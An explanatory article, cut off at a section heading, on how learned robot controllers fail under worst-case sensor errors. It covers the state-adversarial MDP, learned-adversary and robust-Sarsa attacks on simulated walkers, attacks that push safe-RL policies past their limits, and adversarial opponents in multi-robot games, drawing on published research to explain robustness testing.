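# Robustness to Adversarial Observations in Learned Robot Controllers

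## Learned controllers and the sensors they depend on

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers use such controllers to make legged robots walk, to fly drones and to steer cars. The sensors measure the robot's body and its surroundings, and their readings are never exactly right. Most errors do no harm, but some small ones, arriving at a bad moment or in a bad combination, make the robot fall or crash, even though the same controller tolerates random errors of the same size. Researchers who work on robustness to adversarial observations look for these damaging errors and try to build controllers that withstand them.

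The *state* is the true physical condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. The *observation* is what the controller receives about the state from sensors and the software that processes their signals. The learned controller, also called a *policy*, is a function from observations to actions.

### One control cycle

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a policy that makes the four-legged robot ANYmal walk over slopes, stairs and rough ground. Each control cycle begins with the robot's state, meaning its body's tilt and speed, the angle of every joint, and the shape of the ground. Encoders measure the joint angles, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures the body's rotation rate and acceleration. Neither sensor measures the body's speed over the ground, so a program called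 a state estimator estimates it by combining the raw signals.

The policy then receives the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the positions and velocities of the joints, its own previous output, and 108 measurements of terrain height around the robot. From these it computes a target angle for each joint. A simple feedback controller turns each target into motor torque, the feet press on the ground, the body moves, and the cycle starts again from the new state.

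In Rudin and colleagues' set-up this happens 50 times a second, which is at the slow end for walking policies. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) gives their typical range as 50 to 200 cycles a second. The motor controllers below them run at 200 to 1,000 cycles a second, and the route planning above them runs at less than 30.

The policy never has access to the robot's actual state. If the estimator's "down" direction is off by five degrees, the policy receives much the same inputs from a level robot as from one that is leaning by five degrees. It then computes much the same correction, which pushes the level robot towards the ground.

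Cars and drones often divide the work among more modules. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra et al., 2023) describes a common layout in which a perception layer locates obstacles, a planning layer picks waypoints, and a control layer turns the waypoints into motor commands. In other designs, one network maps camera images directly to steering. In both cases, errors in the sensor data carry through to the motors, usually with no person in between to notice them.

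### How a controller learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, collects a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The designer writes the reward. Rudin and colleagues summed nine terms, which mainly reward the robot for following a commanded velocity and penalise it for collisions, high torques and jerky motion. The total reward over one episode is the return, the usual measure of how well a policy does.

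Imitation learning replaces the reward with examples. Engineers record an expert, such as a human driver, and train the policy to give the expert's action for each recorded observation. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on the recorded pairs of observations and actions.

Trial and error on hardware is slow and breaks robots, so most reinforcement learning for walking takes place in simulation. Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of ANYmal robots at once on a single graphics processor, and trained a walking policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven terrain in twenty minutes.

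No simulator matches the world exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the mismatch between a simulator and the real world from the resulting difference in how one policy performs in each. Here, *sim-to-real gap* means the difference in the controller's behaviour. A larger mismatch does not always mean a larger gap. A policy trained in a crude simulator can still work on the robot if it tolerates the mismatch. Even when the simulator is very good, a policy can exploit some quirk of it, scoring very well in simulation but failing on the robot.

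The standard way to get that tolerance is *domain randomization*, which randomly varies the physics, noise and disturbances during training. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the observations at levels measured on the real robot, and every ten seconds pushed the body by up to one metre per second in each horizontal direction. Frey and colleagues credit the technique with much of the recent progress in walking robots, but note that the policy learns an average behaviour that suits no particular robot or terrain best. A more important limitation for what follows is that the draws are random, so the procedure does not steer training towards the combination of errors that would hurt the policy most.

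### What robots measure, and how the readings go wrong

A walking robot relies mainly on its joint encoders and IMU. It often also has contact sensors in its feet, and depth cameras or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to sense the terrain. A drone typically combines satellite positioning with an IMU, a magnetometer for heading and a camera. Cars carry some mix of cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors, though *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, describes an industry trend towards cameras alone, with Tesla as the leading example. Relying on fewer kinds of sensor makes it harder to detect when one is wrong.

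| Error | What happens to the reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | It scatters around the true value | Distances from a depth camera, which scatter more for far surfaces |
| Bias | It is off by a constant amount | An IMU that sits slightly crooked in its housing |
| Drift | The offset grows with time | A heading that software computes by adding up gyroscope readings |
| Delay | It is correct but old | An image that arrives after the car has moved on |
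| Dropout | It goes missing | Lost data packets, or holes in a depth image at the edges of objects |
| Occlusion | Something blocks the view | A parked van in front of a pedestrian |
| Deliberate interference | Somebody alters the signal or the scene | Counterfeit satellite signals (GPS spoofing), or stickers on a traffic sign |

Every row of the table except the last describes *observation noise* in the broad sense, meaning error that nobody chose to cause harm. Simulators tend to model only the first row. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that many simulators add noise from a bell curve of fixed width, whereas the noise of real sensors varies with motion, temperature, lighting and surface, and is correlated from one moment to the next. I expect readers to underrate this correlation.

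Independent sensor errors largely cancel over a dozen control cycles, but in a controller that runs 50 cycles per second, an error that lasts one second pushes the robot the same way 50 times.

Some errors depend on what the robot is doing. *Robotic Sim-to-Real Transfer for Long-Horizon Pick-and-Place Tasks in the Robotic Sim2Real Competition* (2025) describes a mobile robot whose on-board camera images blur when it turns. Domain randomization does not work well against this kind of blur, which is worst during fast motion.

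### Wrong readings, changed physics and pushes

An observation error changes the numbers that reach the policy, but not the robot's weight, its lean or the ground under it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalize this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their model, the policy chooses an action from the false observation, and the robot's next state depends on that action and its true current state.

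A change in the dynamics gives the same command a different effect, even if the sensor readings are perfect. This can happen because the floor is wet, the robot carries a payload, or the battery is low, which reduces the voltage and therefore the available motor torque. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries. A push changes the state directly, but accurate sensors still measure the new state correctly. A fault can also alter a command on its way from the policy to the motor, which researchers call an action disturbance.

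*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks with separate modules for disturbing observations, actions and the environment. Existing algorithms often fell short on the harder tasks even when only one module was active. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sorts methods both by where the disturbance enters and by whether an adversary chooses it. These are separate questions, because a tester can draw either friction values or sensor errors at random, or search for ones that topple the robot.

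A robot that stays upright when an engineer kicks it has shown that it can recover from a push while its sensors measure the effects correctly. This is weak evidence of how it would behave if the readings were wrong. In practice, a change in physical conditions can also cause errors in the robot's observations. Ice changes the dynamics, but it can also corrupt the observation of body speed, because an estimator that infers this speed from the leg joints assumes that the standing foot doesn't slip.

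### Why a wrong action is worse than a wrong label

A controller's action helps determine its next observation, whereas an image classifier's mistake does not make the next photograph harder to classify. If a policy steers a car slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from that position, perhaps at an angle that never occurred in training, which makes the policy more likely to err again.

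*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how many mistakes a policy makes when it imitates an expert. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action with probability *p* per step in situations the expert met. If the steps were independent, it would make about *pT* mistakes in *T* steps. But one early mistake can carry the policy off the expert's path for all the remaining steps, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as *pT*². For ten seconds of walking at 50 control steps a second, *T* is 500. If *p* is one in ten thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.05 with independent steps, while the bound is 25 when one mistake can lead to others.

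That is a worst case, and it depends on how hard it is to recover from a mistake. If an expert could get back on course within a few steps, each mistake adds little, and the total grows only in proportion to *T*, provided that the policy also performs well in the situations its own mistakes lead to. DAgger, the remedy from Ross and colleagues, therefore collects the expert's answers for the situations the learner reaches and adds them to the training data.

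The theoretical results are worse for robots, because their actions, such as torques and steering angles, are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some control problems the errors of any smooth, deterministic imitator grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. They found in experiments that policies that commit to several actions at a time did better, and proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the growth.

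These theorems cover learning errors and assume accurate sensor readings. An observation error also causes a wrong action, so it can compound in the same way. Feedback can undo its effect if the next reading is correct and the robot is still in a recoverable position. The harm an error does therefore depends heavily on when it occurs. An error in the tilt reading that hardly matters while four feet are on the ground may determine whether the robot falls when it is catching itself on one foot.

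### Chance, the worst case and an attacker

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that plans its route from GPS and drives into a wall. In an example with invented numbers, the GPS may be wrong by up to two metres in any direction, and the road passes a metre and a half from the wall. Most random errors are harmless, because they shift the car's estimated position along the road or make the car keep too far from the wall. The worst natural error places the car two metres farther from the wall than it is, just as it passes. Over enough journeys, something close to this may happen by chance. An attacker who counterfeits the satellite signal can produce that error whenever he chooses, and can make it larger than two metres.

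An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to the observation, within a stated limit, that a person or search program chooses to make the controller fail. The same mathematics covers such an attack and the worst natural error within the same limit, so Zhang and colleagues interpret their adversary as either an attacker or worst-case measurement noise. The two may differ in likelihood, which a worst-case analysis does not estimate.

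The *perturbation set* contains all the observations that the adversary may substitute for the true one, and the *budget*, written ε, is the largest allowed change. If a robot leans three degrees and the budget for tilt is two degrees, the set contains every reading from one degree to five. Any policy will look fragile if the budget far exceeds the sensor's possible error, and safe if the budget is tiny. A *threat model* also specifies what the adversary can change, what it knows and what it wants. An adversary that has the policy's full network weights ("white-box") is stronger than one that doesn't ("black-box").

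Errors chosen by an attacker can shift a controller's output much more than random errors of the same size. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 equally weighted readings, each wrong by ε in one direction or the other. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 10ε. If an attacker picks the signs, it can move by 100ε. This advantage grows as the square root of the number of readings, so it is largest for cameras, which supply the most readings. Neural networks are not plain sums, but Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) remark in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that the networks often behave like sums over surprisingly large regions of their input.

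That paper started this line of research. Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari video games, trained with three different algorithms. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Such a change is too small to survive conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image. Kos and Song (2017) independently studied the game Pong in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* and found that deliberately chosen perturbations were about ten times as effective as random noise. They also found that timing mattered. Perturbing only the frames in which the policy's own estimate of future reward was high, about 120 per episode, did far more damage than perturbing about 125 frames at regular intervals.

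## Worst-case observation errors and how they are found in simulation

### A controller for a single number

Suppose a cart should stay on a line, and its state *x* is its distance from that line. From one control step to the next, the state changes by the rule

*x*′ = 1.1*x* + *u*

where *x*′ is the next state and *u* is the controller's command. If the controller does nothing, the distance grows by 10% per step. The controller therefore multiplies its observation by a gain *K* and pushes the other way, so that *u* = −*K*(*x* + *e*). The observation error *e* is at most 0.1 in size. Putting the command into the rule gives

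*x*′ = (1.1 − *K*)*x* − *Ke*

With *K* = 0.6, half of the old distance remains after each step, and the error adds at most 0.06. Lowering *K* to 0.2 reduces the amount the error adds to at most 0.02, but nine tenths of the old distance remains.

If the error is +0.1 or −0.1 at random, independently at each step, the cart's position varies around the line with a standard deviation of 0.069 for *K* = 0.6 and 0.046 for *K* = 0.2. The gentler controller (*K* = 0.2) does better here because it reacts less to each wrong reading. If the error instead stays at +0.1, the cart drifts until the controller's correction balances the error, at a distance of 0.12 for *K* = 0.6 and 0.20 for *K* = 0.2. The gentler controller is now worse, so anyone who chose between the two using only random noise would have picked the wrong one.

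This happens because the cart's position is a sum of past errors. Each error enters with weight *K*, and its effect then shrinks by the factor 1.1 − *K* at every later step. This factor determines how far lasting errors add up, while independent errors largely cancel. With a factor of 0.5 (*K* = 0.6), only the last three or four errors still matter much. With a factor of 0.9 (*K* = 0.2), an error's effect takes about 22 steps to fall to a tenth, so many more errors can add up. The constant error therefore does 1.7 times as much harm as the typical random one for *K* = 0.6, and more than four times as much for *K* = 0.2.

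A constant error is the worst possible one for both of these controllers, but not for every controller. With *K* = 1.6, the cart overshoots the line at every step, and the most harmful error changes sign each time. It drives the cart 0.32 from the line, compared with 0.11 for the constant error, and a tester who tried only constant offsets would miss it. We can work out the worst error by hand for a linear rule acting on one number, but not for a neural network that controls a dozen joints, so researchers search for it in simulation.

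### The state-adversarial model

The standard model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of reaching each next state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, which adds the perturbation set *B*(*s*). In each true state *s*, the adversary picks an observation ŝ from *B*(*s*), and the policy π takes action *a* with probability π(*a* | ŝ). The next state still depends on the true *s*.

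Their analysis assumes an adversary that looks only at the current state and always answers the same state in the same way. For such an adversary and a fixed policy, the worst expected return from each state satisfies a Bellman equation, meaning one that expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

*V*(*s*) = min over ŝ in *B*(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a* | ŝ) Σₛ′ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ( *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′) )

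For each observation the adversary could show, the right-hand side computes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions that observation would trigger. The adversary chooses the observation with the lowest total. *V* appears on both sides, so one starts from a guess, such as zero everywhere, and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass reduces the remaining error to at most γ times its previous size, so the procedure converges to a single answer.

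For an adversary attacking a fixed policy, the policy and the physics together form an environment. The adversary's action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Finding the worst perturbations is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It follows that some deterministic adversary is the worst possible from every state at once, so a tester can ignore randomized adversaries without missing a worse attack.

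How much can the adversary take away? Zhang and colleagues proved that the largest loss of value is at most

α × (the largest change in the policy's action distribution within *B*(*s*), over all states)

An allowed error that barely changes what the policy does can't do much harm. Total variation distance measures this change. It is 0 if the policy's action distributions with and without the error are identical, and 1 if they do not overlap. The constant α equals 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest possible reward.

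The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, although no two returns can differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the action distribution changes by less than about 1%. It is mainly useful as a guide for training, since it suggests penalising policies whose actions change sharply when the observation changes slightly. A controller with a small bound can still perform badly. In the cart example, *K* = 0 makes the controller immune to every observation error, but the cart runs away from its line.

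### Why there may be no best policy

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state and needs no memory or randomness. Zhang and colleagues showed with a small example that when an adversary controls the observations, there may be no policy that is best from every state, and the best policy from a given state may need memory or randomness.

The example has three states and two actions, A and B. Action B earns a reward of 1 per step in state 1, and action A earns the same in states 2 and 3. The other action in each state earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one.

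| Policy | Worst return from state 1 | Worst return from states 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The right action for the observed state | 0 | 0 |
| A coin flip between A and B | 50 | 50 |
| Always A | 0 | 100 |

The policy that is perfect without an adversary scores zero, because the adversary shows state 2 whenever the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise. The coin-flip policy ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot affect it. Always choosing A is perfect from states 2 and 3, since A moves back and forth between them, but it gets stuck in state 1.

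A policy that is best from every starting state would have to earn the full 100 from states 2 and 3 and also earn something from state 1. To earn anything from state 1, it must sometimes choose B when it observes state 1. The adversary can then show state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3, and the policy loses reward there. So no memoryless policy (one that acts only on the current observation) is best from every starting state, and a designer has to decide which starting states matter most.

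In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) build on a more optimistic result from their earlier work. If *B*(*s*) contains only observations that leave the optimal action unchanged, then a best robust policy exists, and it is also the best policy without an adversary. They argue that this condition holds in most practical tasks. That seems plausible for a video game with a handful of buttons, where small changes in the picture rarely change which button is best. It is less convincing for motors, because the best torque usually shifts a little whenever the state does. In the cart example, every nonzero error changes the apparent best command.

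### Fragile networks and fragile policies

A policy can fail under small observation errors for two reasons, which need different remedies. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these reasons using the example of a robot on a grid of squares.

Small observation errors can cause a policy to fail partly because its neural network can extract the wrong features from an image. In the game Pong, a policy has to extract the ball's position and speed from the picture. Tiny pixel changes, like those in the early attacks on video games, can make the network extract the wrong position. Even if the policy would respond sensibly to the correct position, its action is then based on the wrong one.

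The grid example uses no neural network, so the robot's failure cannot come from a network's misjudgment. Its policy is a lookup table, computed exactly, with one action per square. The robot earns 1 for reaching a target square and loses 1 whenever it hits a trap. The adversary can only replace the square the robot observes with one of the four neighbouring squares. Without the adversary, the robot walks straight to the target. With the adversary, it repeatedly walks into a trap and never reaches the target. The policy is fragile because its route passes so close to the traps that an error of one square is enough to make the robot hit one.

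*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives a more familiar example of a fragile policy. A traveller can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is better in thick fog. Making the traveller's steps less sensitive to what he sees does not help much once he has chosen the narrow bridge, so he needs to consider the fog when he picks the route.

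Memory can also help. Zhang and colleagues used a planning program to compute a policy for the grid that takes past observations into account, with the same fixed adversary. The policy has only eight memory states, yet it reaches the target with a nearly perfect reward. A sequence of positions that doesn't fit the robot's own moves is evidence that some are false, even though a single false position is hard to detect. However, such planners only work for small problems, and this policy was computed for a known adversary.

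### Four ways to search for a harmful error

A walking robot has far too many states for the Bellman procedure, so researchers approximate the worst case with attacks of increasing strength. The four attacks below use the same perturbation set, in which each number in the observation may change by at most ε, independently of the others.

**Random noise** draws every number uniformly from its allowed range. It needs no knowledge of the policy, and it serves as the baseline.

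**Maximal action difference**, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, searches for the allowed observation that changes the policy's action the most. For a Gaussian policy, the search maximizes the squared distance between the mean actions for the true and false observations, with each squared component divided by the policy's variance in that component. It takes small gradient ascent steps and clips the result to the allowed range. The distance and its gradient are both zero at the true observation, so the search adds a little random noise to get started. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient.

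The weakness of this attack is that the largest change in action may not be the most harmful. A robot may swing a leg much higher than planned without harm, yet fall over because of a small change at the ankle.

**Robust Sarsa** estimates the harm a false observation would do. The attacker first watches the policy π run and trains a second network, *Q*(*s*, *a*), to predict the return that follows when the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. The training uses Sarsa (state, action, reward, state, action), a classic method for learning such predictions. At each step of the attack, the attacker searches for the false observation ŝ that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest predicted return in the true state, that is, the lowest *Q*(*s*, π(ŝ)).

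Earlier attacks used the *Q* network from the policy's own training. When the training algorithm didn't produce one, researchers instead minimized the predicted value of the observed state. This finds observations that look bad, but the actions they trigger may be harmless. Even with a *Q* network, the predictions can change sharply when the action changes slightly, which misdirects the search. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for such sharp changes during training, which is why the method's name includes "robust".

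Robust Sarsa learns *Q* from undisturbed runs, so *Q* estimates the value of each action assuming that the robot receives correct readings from then on. The method can therefore still miss an error that does little harm now but makes a worse one possible half a second later.

**The learned adversary**, from the 2021 paper, can do that. It uses the fact that finding the worst adversary is a reinforcement learning problem, and it solves the problem with the same kind of algorithm that trained the robot:

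1. Freeze the robot's policy, and create a second neural network, the adversary, with random weights.
2. Give the adversary the true state *s*. It outputs a perturbation Δ.
3. Add Δ to *s* and clip the result to the allowed range, which gives the false observation ŝ.
4. Let the robot's policy choose an action from ŝ.
5. Advance the simulator from the true state *s* by one step, and record the robot's reward *r* and the next state *s*′.
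6. Store *s*, Δ and *s*′ together with the adversary's reward, −*r*.
7. After a batch of such steps, adjust the adversary so that perturbations which led to a low return for the robot become more likely. Then collect a new batch, and repeat.

This attack is black-box in the sense that it only needs to run the policy, without access to its weights. But it makes other strong assumptions. The adversary sees the true state at every step and can practise against the frozen policy as often as it likes. Both are easy to arrange in a simulator. Someone trying to crash a real robot would have neither, unless they had a good simulator and a copy of the policy.

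Training an adversary can also fail, as any reinforcement learning can. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained between 100 and 200 adversaries for each policy, with different training settings, and reported the most damaging one. They call this attack "optimal", in quotation marks, because training is not guaranteed to find the true worst case.

### What the attacks did to simulated robots

MuJoCo is a physics simulator with a set of standard walking tasks. Hopper is a single leg that hops, Walker2d has two legs, HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and Ant has four legs. The reward is mostly for moving forward. The *natural return* is the return without perturbation, and the *worst-case return* is the lowest that any of the attacks produced. Zhang and colleagues reported these averages in 2021, each over 50 episodes, for policies trained with PPO (proximal policy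 optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and no protection against attacks:

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
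| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

For Ant, all of the observation errors came from the same range, but their effects differed. Random noise reduced the return by 7%. Robust Sarsa brought the robot almost to a standstill, and the learned adversary made it walk backwards, so the return was negative.

Random noise alone cut the return of Hopper and Walker2d by about a third, so these policies are not robust to noise in general. Results also differ between training runs. For the same task, budget and algorithm, the 2020 paper reported that random noise cut Walker2d's return by only 3%. Because of this variation, the 2021 study trained 21 policies for each set-up and reported the one with median robustness. In the 2020 paper, random noise did not reduce a humanoid's return, but the strongest attack cut it from 5,271 to 884.

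The comparison with random noise overstates the effect of choosing the direction of the errors. The noise is drawn independently at each step, and the cart example shows that independent errors do especially little harm. An adversary benefits both from choosing the direction of its errors and from repeating them. Testing a constant or slowly drifting offset would separate the two effects and would also better resemble a badly calibrated sensor, but the 2021 comparison did not include such an attack.

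The numbers in the table are now mainly of historical interest because attacks have improved. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes PA-AD, a 2022 attack in which a learned part outputs the direction to push the robot's action, and a numerical search then finds an allowed observation that pushes it that way. The learned part no longer has to output a perturbation for every sensor reading or pixel, so the method also works on camera-like inputs.

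In 2025, Li and colleagues ran both methods on newly trained standard policies. Their Ant policy scored 5,381 without an attack and 5,329 under random noise. Its score fell to −1,398 under the learned adversary and to −3,107 under PA-AD. The Hopper policy scored lower under the learned adversary (79) than under PA-AD (823), so a tester who relied on PA-AD alone would have overestimated its worst-case return tenfold. Running several attacks and keeping the lowest score is therefore safest, though that score is still only an upper limit on the true worst-case return.

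Policies trained to resist these attacks do much better, as the next section describes. The return is also a crude measure of damage. A score of 636 for Hopper could mean that the robot fell early or that it hopped very slowly, and these are very different outcomes for the owner of a physical robot.

### What ε measures

In these tasks, the program first normalizes the observations, typically by subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that joint angles, speeds and heights all have a similar spread. The budget ε applies to the normalized numbers. An ε of 0.15 then means 0.15 standard deviations of each reading, as measured during training, not a 15% error or 0.15 radians.

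Suppose that during training a knee's angle had a standard deviation of 0.4 radians and its speed had one of 5 radians per second. The adversary may then shift the angle by 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, and the speed by 0.75 radians per second. A decent joint encoder's error is far smaller than 3.4 degrees. When a robot's feet are slipping, however, the error in its estimated body speed may be larger than ε allows. A single ε therefore allows too much error for some sensors and too little for others.

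The physical size of ε also depends on how the robot moved in training. If a policy makes the robot take long strides, the joint angles vary widely, so the same ε allows larger errors in degrees than it would for a policy that produces a shuffling gait. Comparing ε across tasks is even less meaningful. In the 2020 paper, it ranges from 0.05 for Walker2d to 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm.

The perturbation set also does not require the false readings to be consistent with each other. The adversary can raise the reported angle of a joint from one step to the next while reporting that the joint is turning the other way. Some physical faults could produce this, such as a failure in one of two separate sensors, but many of the allowed combinations probably correspond to no fault. To draw a conclusion about a robot's hardware from one of these results, an engineer would have to convert ε to physical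 units for each sensor, compare it with the data sheets, and exclude combinations that no fault or attacker could cause.

### Attacks on safety limits

All the attacks described so far are designed to reduce the robot's reward, which doesn't always make the robot dangerous. For example, a delivery robot that stops in the middle of an empty corridor gets no reward but doesn't hurt anyone.

Safe reinforcement learning treats cost separately from reward. The designer defines a cost, for instance 1 for each step spent above a speed limit, and a threshold κ. Training aims to maximize reward while keeping the policy's expected total cost below κ. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied how observation errors affect such policies.

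Liu and colleagues point out that most interesting problems have "tempting" policies, which earn more reward than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy must break the limit, since otherwise it would be the best safe policy. This suggests an odd attack, in which the adversary picks observations that make the robot earn *more* reward. If a car earns reward for speed and must keep to a speed limit, the adversary could make the measured speed too low. The car then accelerates past the limit and earns extra reward. Liu and colleagues call this the maximum-reward attack and compare it with a maximum-cost attack, which aims directly at violations. The first uses learned predictions of reward and the second uses learned predictions of cost, in the same way as robust Sarsa uses *Q*.

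The experiments used simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots on two tasks. In the Run task, the robot should move fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it should run around a circle that lies partly outside the permitted zone. The policies were trained with a standard safe learning method, without any training against attacks. The table also includes a variant of the maximal action difference attack that is applied only when the predicted cost is high.

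| Task | Cost, no attack | Cost, timed action difference | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack | Reward, before and during the maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 3.7 | 184 | 184 | 561 → 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0 | 1.8 | 79 | 79 | 346 → 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.5 | 66 | 121 | 703 → 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 22 | 39 | 89 | 447 → 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 29 | 24 | 20 | 707 → 122 |
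| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 5.3 | 67 | 81 | 187 → 232 |

In the Run tasks, the robots constantly broke their limits while their reward rose slightly, so an operator monitoring only task performance would have seen nothing wrong. The untimed version of maximal action difference was good at lowering rewards but mostly failed to increase violations, and in Car-Circle it caused fewer than random noise. Liu and colleagues explain that a robot that performs badly may stay away from the risky regions.

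The maximum-reward attack fits the paper's description of it as stealthy in only four of the six tasks. The reward fell by a third in Car-Circle and collapsed in Drone-Circle. Drone-Circle is also the only task where the timed action-difference attack caused more cost than either of the purpose-built attacks.

One possible explanation is that the drone crashed early. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) notes that an episode's total cost is the rate of violations multiplied by the number of steps, so an attack that ends the episode early can lower the total while doing more damage. For example, a robot that breaks a limit in 10% of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 100. If a stronger attack makes it break the limit in 60% of its steps but fall over after 50 steps, the total cost is only 30. The paper therefore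 also reports the violation rate per step and how often episodes end early, which any safety test should probably do.

That paper also assumes a less informed attacker, one without access to the policy's weights or its learned predictions of cost. The attacker instead uses recorded demonstrations to build an imitation of the policy, a model of how the robot moves, and a score for how unsafe an observation looks. It uses these substitutes to search for harmful perturbations, then applies them to the actual controller.

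### Adversaries that can only move

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) studies an adversary that controls a second body in the same simulated scene and can influence the victim's observations only by moving that body. Similarly, a pedestrian can change what a car observes by choosing where to walk, but cannot edit the numbers in the car's computer.

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had trained for two-player games between simulated robots, by playing them against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. In the game *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Each robot observes its own joints and contact forces, and the positions of the other's joints. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for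 20 million steps, without access to the runner's weights.

The new blocker wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary one, although it never stands up. It falls to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner loses its balance even though nobody is in its way.

To test whether the blocker's position was the cause, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its readings of the opponent's joints with a fixed, typical starting position. Masking increased the runner's losses against the ordinary blocker from 47% to 78% of games. Against the adversary, however, the runner won 99% of games when it could not see its opponent's position.

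Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner falls simply because its opponent's behavior is unfamiliar, using one opponent that moves at random and one that lies limp. Both won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass*, so unfamiliarity alone does not make the runner fall, and the adversary had to find particular positions that do. In a second game, a penalty shoot-out, the random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so unfamiliarity probably accounts for a good part of the effect there.

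The attack has limits. In a sumo game, where a player loses by falling over, the adversary could not lie down, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, which was worse than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged victims were much harder to defeat than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary being able to influence fewer of their readings, which fits the earlier point that an attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. Four-legged bodies are also more stable, which may explain part of the difference.

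Strictly speaking, these games involve no observation error, because the runner's sensors correctly show the blocker lying there. More accurate sensors would not help, nor would a runtime check that compares one sensor with another. For robots that work among people and vehicles, an adversary who can only choose how to move is a more realistic threat than one with write access to every sensor. However, the games are pure contests, and the adversary trained for millions of steps against an opponent that never changed. A person on the street could not practise this way, but could use a trick that someone else found in simulation.

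In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Gleave recommends testing safety-critical policies by training an adversary against them. The victim policies did well on average against a range of normal and random opponents, but lost to an adversary that a human tester would hardly have thought of, because it doesn't look threatening. A successful attack proves that the policy is at least that easy to exploit, but a failed one may only mean that the search wasn't good enough.

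He and his colleagues also tried to fix the victim by training it for another 20 million steps, with half of the games against the adversary and half against a normal opponent. The victim learned to beat that adversary and lost little of its ordinary skill. But when they repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found a new adversary that beat it, this time by tripping it.

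## Training a controller to withstand observation errors

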